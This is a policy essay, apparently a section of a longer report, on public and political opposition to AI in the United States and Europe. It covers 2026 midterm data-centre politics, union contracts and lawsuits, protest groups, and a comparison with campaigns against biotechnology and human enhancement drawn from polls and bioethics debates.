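Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him. But Democrats won nearly everywhere, and Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, points to high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party as reasons.

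Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, made the best attempt to isolate the effect by comparing 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same states. In strongly Republican counties where developers had only proposed a data centre, the gap was 1.1 points after adjusting for past voting, population and race. Humans First has an interest in this result, and it says in its memo that the figures show an association but do not prove a cause.

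In the strongly Republican counties that already had data centres, the Republican vote fell while the Democratic vote barely changed, so some Republicans may have stayed at home rather than switched sides. Even if data centres caused the whole 2.2-point shift, a state with 30% of its voters in the affected counties would move by about 0.7 points, which would change the winner only in a very close election.

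Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, is a more plausible case. Data centres' effect on bills was a major issue when Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025. They won a third this November and took control for the first time since 1996. Data centres probably mattered more in these elections than in a contest for governor, because the commission deals directly with the cost that voters were angry about.

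Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $250 million from the AI and cryptocurrency industries into the midterms, but most of what they spent on competitive races supported candidates who lost, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI super PACs also lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

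The industry may have had more influence in the congressional primary that Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost in June. Leading the Future and its main rival together spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). AI money is more likely to have decided this race than any other for Congress, but it was spent on both sides, and nobody has shown that Bores would otherwise have won. Even if the money did decide the race, that would not show that voters chose a candidate because of his views on AI.

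### Strikes, lawsuits and protests

Workers have won more from their employers than campaigners have won from AI developers.

| Group | Size | Tactic | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | 11,500 | 148-day strike, 2023 | Limits on studios' use of AI | Studios can't make them use it |
| Hollywood actors | 160,000 | 118-day strike, 2023 | Control over digital copies of themselves | Consent and pay |
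| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | 45,000 | 3-day strike, 2024 | No fully automated ports | Agreed until 2030 |
| Authors suing Anthropic | About 500,000 books | Class action | Payment for copied books | $1.5 billion settlement |
| PauseAI | About 60 at a 2025 London protest | Protests and lobbying | A treaty to pause the most powerful AI | No pause |

None of the three union contracts limits what an AI company may build. They determine who controls the technology at work and who gets paid, and a union that wins those terms can accept better AI for a while. But general AI could eventually do most of its members' jobs. Compensating an actor whom no studio will ever hire again would cost far more than paying for a digital copy, which is fairly cheap. Unions that now bargain over terms might therefore come to oppose general AI itself.

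In the authors' case, a judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The settlement of about $3,000 a book therefore paid for past copying and left the company free to continue training. Record companies have also moved from suing AI music firms to licensing songs to some of them. Most of these plaintiffs were willing to accept payment. Some writers and artists would refuse permission however much a company offered, but they too could accept general AI trained on other people's work.

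Parents have sued AI companies over their children's suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025 and agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his suicide. The families asked for damages and safer products, which a company could provide while still trying to build general AI.

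### Who would still object

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. At a protest in June 2025, it accused Google DeepMind of releasing a model without the safety information the company had promised, and 60 British parliamentarians later signed its letter making the same complaint. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban. Police have arrested several of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

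Religious leaders reach far more people, but most ask for less. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members. In 2024, Pope Francis called for a ban on weapons that choose whom to kill without human control. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note from January 2025, the Vatican said that AI should complement human intelligence, not replace it, and warned that people who look to AI for meaning risk a kind of idolatry. Money would not resolve that objection, but it concerns how people regard AI and is not a demand that nobody build it. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advised Francis on AI, went further and signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence.

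Meanwhile, AI use keeps growing. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT went from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million that October. This growth gives investors more reason to fund new models, so someone who votes against a local data centre can still help to finance one elsewhere by using AI.

It is less clear how many opponents of data centres would change their minds if companies offered money. Abbott's pause was explicitly conditional, since he wanted data centres to "pay their own way", and voters in Perry, Ohio, asked only that developers seeking certain tax breaks give the community financial guarantees. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of its data centres' electricity and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres still rose between the spring and summer. People may not have believed such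 promises, or may have cared just as much about noise and land. Even frequent AI users mostly opposed having a data centre nearby, so evidently many opponents still want to use AI.

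## How opposition to AI compares with opposition to biotechnology and human enhancement

Opponents of biotechnology were campaigning long before most of them had heard of general AI, and they have won more than opponents of AI have. They kept GM crops out of most European fields and helped make human cloning unacceptable almost everywhere. Some also oppose human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond what health requires.

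### Who objected, and to what

Religious conservatives objected mainly to the destruction of embryos. In a lecture on conservatives and biotechnology, Wolfson (2003) quoted members of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics who held that an embryo is already a human life and an equal member of the species. If they were right, scientists who cloned embryos for research and then destroyed them would be killing people on an industrial scale. Many opponents of abortion objected to this more than to cloning a baby, because someone who cloned a baby would at least intend it to live.

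Wolfson also described broader fears that biotechnology might change how people think about parenthood, work and achievement, and might eventually bring about a "posthuman" age. He thought the change in ideas was the more serious danger, and that it could begin before anyone used the technology. A society that merely accepted cloning might start to see children as products.

Environmental and consumer groups concentrated on GM food. In a statement carried in GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* (2010), Greenpeace used an EU survey to argue that more Europeans were turning against GM food. Disability advocates objected to embryo screening. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that parents who reject an embryo because of one trait let that trait stand for the whole person.

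*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) describes critics on the left too. The liberal bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews called for a treaty against cloning and inheritable genetic changes, partly because they feared enhanced people might enslave or slaughter everyone else. Hughes campaigns for enhancement, so his account of its opponents is not neutral, but it does show how varied they were. Each group could achieve its aims without the others. For example, Greenpeace could keep GM maize out of Austria without taking a position on embryos.

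### Arguments from dignity, givenness and equality

Bioconservatives oppose using technology to alter human nature, usually on moral grounds. Bioliberals would ban an enhancement only if it were harmful or unfair. In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu (2016) try to work out what bioconservatives are really defending, because they think bioliberals often dismiss them too quickly.

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, argued that people's disgust at cloning contains wisdom, even if they can't explain it. He thought enhancement threatened human dignity, but admitted that "initial repugnances are hard to translate into sound moral arguments". Roache and Savulescu reply that people feel disgust at different things, so they need another way to decide who is right. Disgust can also fade. The doctor Raymond Vande Wiele sabotaged a colleague's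 attempt at IVF in the 1970s, but was helping to run an IVF clinic about ten years later.

A conservative can answer that traditions contain the experience of many generations, who together probably knew more than today's enthusiasts. This is a good reason for caution, but tradition also includes a long history of people trying to become healthier, stronger and cleverer. Roache and Savulescu suspect Kass of status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias, under which someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower average human intelligence should explain why the present level is the best one.

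The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that all people share some essential quality that entitles them to respect. He called it "factor X" and conceded that he couldn't define it simply. Roache and Savulescu imagine a treatment that gives people more of whatever bioconservatives value, such as wisdom, humility and gratitude. If enhancement is wrong only because it destroys these qualities, bioconservatives should welcome the treatment. If they still object, they must think that enhancement is dehumanising in itself, or that people can have too much of a good quality.

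The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to enhancement because he thinks it reflects a wish to master everything. He wants parents to appreciate their children as gifts, with an "openness to the unbidden". A bioliberal can point out that parents already choose schools, diets and piano lessons. Wolfson adopts the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's answer that people can rethink or reject their upbringing, but can't do the same with their genes. A child whose parents chose its genes might therefore never feel fully free, or fully equal to the people who chose them. The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and it is hard to see why getting them by chance should make a child freer.

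McKibben's 2003 book *Enough* also argued that parents who didn't want to enhance their children might feel forced to because other parents were doing it, and that each improvement would soon be out of date.

McKibben's argument applies to AI better than the others, since it describes much the same trap as the race between AI developers. The arguments about givenness concern altering people, and general AI doesn't change anyone's genes. Christian Brugger, a Catholic theologian, told Pew Research Center in 2016 that God had set limits, including respect for "our bodily nature", but a data centre doesn't obviously break that limit.

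But people who fear that AI will kill everyone argue from harm, which bioliberals already accept as a reason for a ban, so they don't need to persuade anyone about human nature. They do have to defend a prediction that experts disagree about. In the debate over embryo research, everyone agreed that the research destroyed embryos and disagreed only about whether that was wrong.

### What people told pollsters

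The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) reports a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries. Only 27% of people in the EU supported GM food, but 63% approved of research on embryonic stem cells and 56% approved of research to enhance human performance. So at least a third approved of embryonic stem cell research without supporting GM food.

Even opposition to GM crops depended on what the modification did and where the gene came from. Support rose to 33% for apples that needed less pesticide because of a gene from another species, and to 55% if the gene came from a plant that could breed with apples naturally. Opponents of GM food worried most about safety, then about the lack of any benefit to them.

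Since 2010, Europeans have become more hopeful about both biotechnology and enhancement. The table shows the share who expected, in 2010 and in autumn 2024, that each technology would have a positive effect on life over the next 20 years. The 2024 results come from Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology*.

| Technology | 2010 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
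| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 59% | 71% | 73% |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 53% | 70% | 67% |
| Nuclear energy | 39% | 46% | 56% |
| AI | Not asked | 61% | 55% |

AI came last in 2024, just behind nuclear energy. Europeans were much more hopeful about "brain and cognitive enhancement", although the 73% who endorsed it may have been thinking of treatments for dementia rather than ways to make healthy people cleverer.

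Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who favours enhancement, predicted in the Pew interview that attitudes would soften, because people judge future technologies by abstract principles but become more practical once they can use them, as they did with IVF and heart transplants. The European figures for biotechnology fit this fairly well, though one person in five had no opinion in 2010 and some of the rise may come from people making up their minds. Optimism about AI instead fell by six points between 2021 and 2024, while ChatGPT was making it familiar. Familiarity made little difference to opinions of GM food either, since people who had looked into it were not much more likely than others to think it safe or useful in 2010.

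Americans are warier of enhancement. Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac (2016) surveyed 4,726 adults for *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*. They found that 69% were worried about brain chips that would help healthy people concentrate, and only 32% would want one. Respondents were almost evenly split on editing their own baby's genes to prevent serious disease, which 48% wanted and 50% did not. Among the most religious, 64% thought this kind of gene editing meddled with nature and crossed a line, compared with 28% of the least religious.

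Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) put both subjects in one survey of 10,260 adults, a year before ChatGPT. It asked whether widespread use of particular technologies would be good or bad for society:

| Technology | Good idea | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chips for faster thinking | 13% | 56% |
| Driverless cars | 26% | 44% |
| Police use of facial recognition | 46% | 27% |
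| Powered exoskeletons for manual workers | 33% | 24% |

People reacted to specific technologies rather than to "AI" or "enhancement" as a whole. They disliked driverless cars more than exoskeletons, although both use AI and exoskeletons are also an enhancement. Only 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about half since 2023.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the newest large American survey on the subject, questioned 2,517 adults in October 2025. About 60% expected at least some benefit to society, and 86% expected at least some risk. About 60% agreed that gene editing would cross boundaries "that should never be crossed". Fewer, 48%, agreed that humanity should not have the power to make changes that children inherit, though many people chose the middle option on questions like this.

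Public support for embryo screening depends mostly on its purpose. According to Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported screening embryos for health conditions or traits that depend on many genes, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. In an earlier poll reported in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, about seven in ten favoured gene editing to prevent a fatal disease, while seven in ten opposed using it to alter intelligence or athletic talent.

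Yet Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reported that 43% of Americans in a 2023 survey said they would be happy to screen their own embryos for intelligence. If that figure and Harvard's are both right, some people would use a test they don't approve of in general. McKibben's argument about competition would explain that, but so might the different wording of the surveys' questions.

Campaigners exaggerate these poll results, much as they do with polls on AI. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (Brown, 2025) reports that four in five people had "at least some concerns" about how embryo screening could be used, a figure that includes people with only minor concerns. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, then told its readers that 80% of voters did not want Silicon Valley to "hack" reproduction.

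### Where AI's opponents are stronger and weaker

Opponents of biotechnology had several advantages that AI's opponents lack, but AI's opponents have far more support from the people who build the technology.

| | Biotechnology and enhancement | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral line | Making a cloned or gene-edited child | No agreed line |
| Organisations | Churches, bioethics institutes, environmental groups | Mostly small, recent campaign groups |
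| Permission before use | Ethics boards, drug regulators, licences | Seldom needed to train a model |
| Visible products | Food that shops can label | Chatbots and data centres, but not training |
| Personal benefit | Small for most people so far | Large for many users |
| Americans most opposed | Republicans, on gene editing | Democrats, on the speed of AI |
| Scientists in the field | Mostly defended it, with narrow pauses | Many fear the outcome |

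A ban on cloning children is easy to understand, and everyone can tell when somebody has broken it. A limit of 10²⁴ operations for training an AI model means little to most people, and nobody feels revulsion at a training run slightly above it. The closest thing AI's opponents have to a natural boundary is the limit of human ability. In Funk and colleagues' survey, 47% thought synthetic blood was an appropriate use of technology if it let people match their own physical peak, but only 28% did if it took them far beyond the abilities of any known human. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence draws a similar line. But a model can pass human ability in one subject after another, with no single moment when everyone would agree that it had crossed the line.

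The older movements could also rely on existing institutions. Wolfson gave his lecture at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative institute in Washington. Twenty-two years later, the same institute published Brown's poll with detailed proposals, including a ban on selling tests that predict an embryo's intelligence or looks. Few groups that oppose general AI have lasted that long or have the support of churches.

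Regulators helped even more. A British clinic needs a licence to create or use embryos, and an American company needs the drug regulator's permission to try gene editing in patients. Opponents of such work can win simply because an official keeps refusing permission. AI's opponents must first persuade a government to create a regulator with that power. American embryo screening resembles AI in this respect, since companies can sell predictions with little oversight, and it is spreading although many people dislike it. The public would apparently accept stricter rules for both human enhancement and AI. In Pew's 2022 survey, 83% wanted higher safety standards for brain chips than for existing medical devices, and 87% wanted higher standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones.

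Shoppers could refuse GM food without waiting for a law, and in the late 1990s British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products to keep customers. By contrast, when someone cancels a chatbot subscription, the company loses a little revenue but can keep training its models. Local opposition to data centres has achieved more than boycotts of chatbots, perhaps partly because data centres are the most visible part of AI.

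Most people also give up very little by refusing gene editing. In Renner and colleagues' survey, 66% expected little or no benefit to themselves. AI, by contrast, already helps hundreds of millions of people write, study and program. A ban on superintelligence could let them keep these tools, but they would have to trust that it would do so.

Republicans are more worried than Democrats about gene editing, but Democrats are now more worried about AI. Renner and colleagues found that 64% of Republicans considered gene editing mostly or very risky for society, compared with 44% of Democrats. Conservatives who object to gene editing on moral grounds won't necessarily support a law against AI. In Pew's 2022 survey, most Republicans were more concerned that government would go too far in regulating these technologies than that it would do too little.

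A movement can also provoke its opponents into organising. Hughes thinks that under Bush, Kass's council and the religious right pushed bioethicists who had been critical of radical enhancement to defend people's right to it. If opposition to AI becomes a Democratic cause, it may give Republicans a reason to defend AI companies they don't much like.

Support from scientists in the field is a great advantage that AI's opponents have over opponents of biotechnology. Berg and his colleagues asked for a narrow pause in genetic engineering and then went back to work, and most plant scientists defended GM crops against the public. Hubinger of Anthropic gave a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, while no senior scientist at a seed company made a comparable estimate for GM maize. But scientific authority may not settle the matter. In the 2010 survey, most Europeans with science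 degrees were unwilling to support GM food, even though most specialists defended it.

### Early forecasts of the fight over AI

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, predicted in his 2005 book *The Artilect War* that humanity would split over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than itself. He called the supporters "Cosmists" and the opponents "Terrans", and predicted that a war between them late in this century would kill billions. He expected the Terrans to attack first, before the machines became too powerful to fight.

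De Garis was right that the question would divide people outside the laboratory, and it is too early to say that he was wrong about the war. But the division looks quite different from the one he imagined. Most people who build AI say they want to benefit humanity, not replace it, and many of them want to slow down. Their opponents mainly use petitions, ballots and bills. Among serious proposals, the MIRI draft treaty comes closest to a Terran attack, because it would allow governments to strike a forbidden data centre as a last resort.

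Hughes also predicted a growing risk of violence, which had some precedents. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose campaign against industrial technology ended in 1996, killed three people and injured 23. In 2011, anarchists who cited him claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists and laboratories in several countries. Hughes thought apocalyptic Christians and other far-right groups might turn to violence next, since some already believed that enhancement and thinking machines were part of the end times.

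These groups have not led the opposition to AI. Some of its leaders came from transhumanism, the movement Hughes belonged to, which hopes to overcome human limits through technology. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence. In 2012, the Singularity Institute, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. It is now called MIRI and wants a halt. Hughes noticed that transhumanists were taking catastrophic risks more seriously, but he was puzzled that people who feared runaway AI did so little beyond giving small sums to research, and he didn't foresee that they would turn to treaties.

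In May 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller forecast a moral backlash strong enough to delay general AI beyond 2043. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke it. He predicted that people would come to see AI research as evil, so researchers would leave, investors would sell, suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies, and governments would find a ban much easier to pass. He modeled this on human cloning, where he thought stigma had made restrictions possible.

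Miller's forecast has 17 years left, and parts of it look more plausible than they did in 2023. Young people's fear for their jobs has grown, a few prominent researchers have resigned, and legislators have proposed bans. But investors still put most venture capital into AI companies, and AI research remains a respectable career. Towns that refuse a data centre deny AI developers something they need, as Miller expected suppliers to do, but usually because of local costs and nuisance rather than moral stigma.

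The comparison with cloning is also weak because people rejected cloned children before anyone could have one, whereas they would have to turn against AI while using it every day. The fall in European optimism shows that people can turn against a technology they are familiar with. But being disappointed with a product is much milder than treating the people who make it as evil.

### Bioconservatives and enhancers against AI

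Some bioconservatives have joined the opposition to AI. McKibben wanted to stop research on general AI as early as 2003. The Vatican, which opposes research that destroys embryos, has also issued warnings about AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, campaigned in 2025 against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

Not all of the movement has joined them. American religious conservatives built much of their bioethics around abortion, and AI does not threaten embryos. Conservatives are also used to dismissing fears of automation. Wolfson began his lecture by recalling that liberals in the 1960s had feared it would cause mass unemployment, and he was proud that conservatives had helped to debunk this "utter fantasy". His second worry, about ideas changing before practices do, may apply better to AI. A conservative who fears that parents will come to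 see children as products could equally fear that companies will come to see people as inferior machines.

Other opponents of AI want to enhance humans instead. As Hughes recounts, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued for raising human intelligence to stay ahead of machines. Most people who expected superintelligence doubted this would work, because engineers can improve a computer much faster than a brain. A halt to AI development would remove that objection, since AI would stop improving. Yudkowsky has suggested using the time to make people intelligent enough to work out how to build AI safely, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advance technologies for choosing children's genes.

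A plan that relies on enhancing embryos needs a very long halt to AI development. A child born in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053, and a ban with a 2% risk of failing each year has only about a 60% chance of lasting 25 years. Enhancing adults could be faster, but nobody knows how to raise an adult's intelligence by close to the amount needed.

Kass and Yudkowsky could in principle support the same ban on superintelligence, since neither would need to accept the other's reasons. They would disagree about what to do next. A bioconservative who stopped AI to protect human nature would be unlikely to want to spend the next 25 years redesigning human nature. A campaign that presented enhancement as the purpose of a halt could also lose many religious voters.
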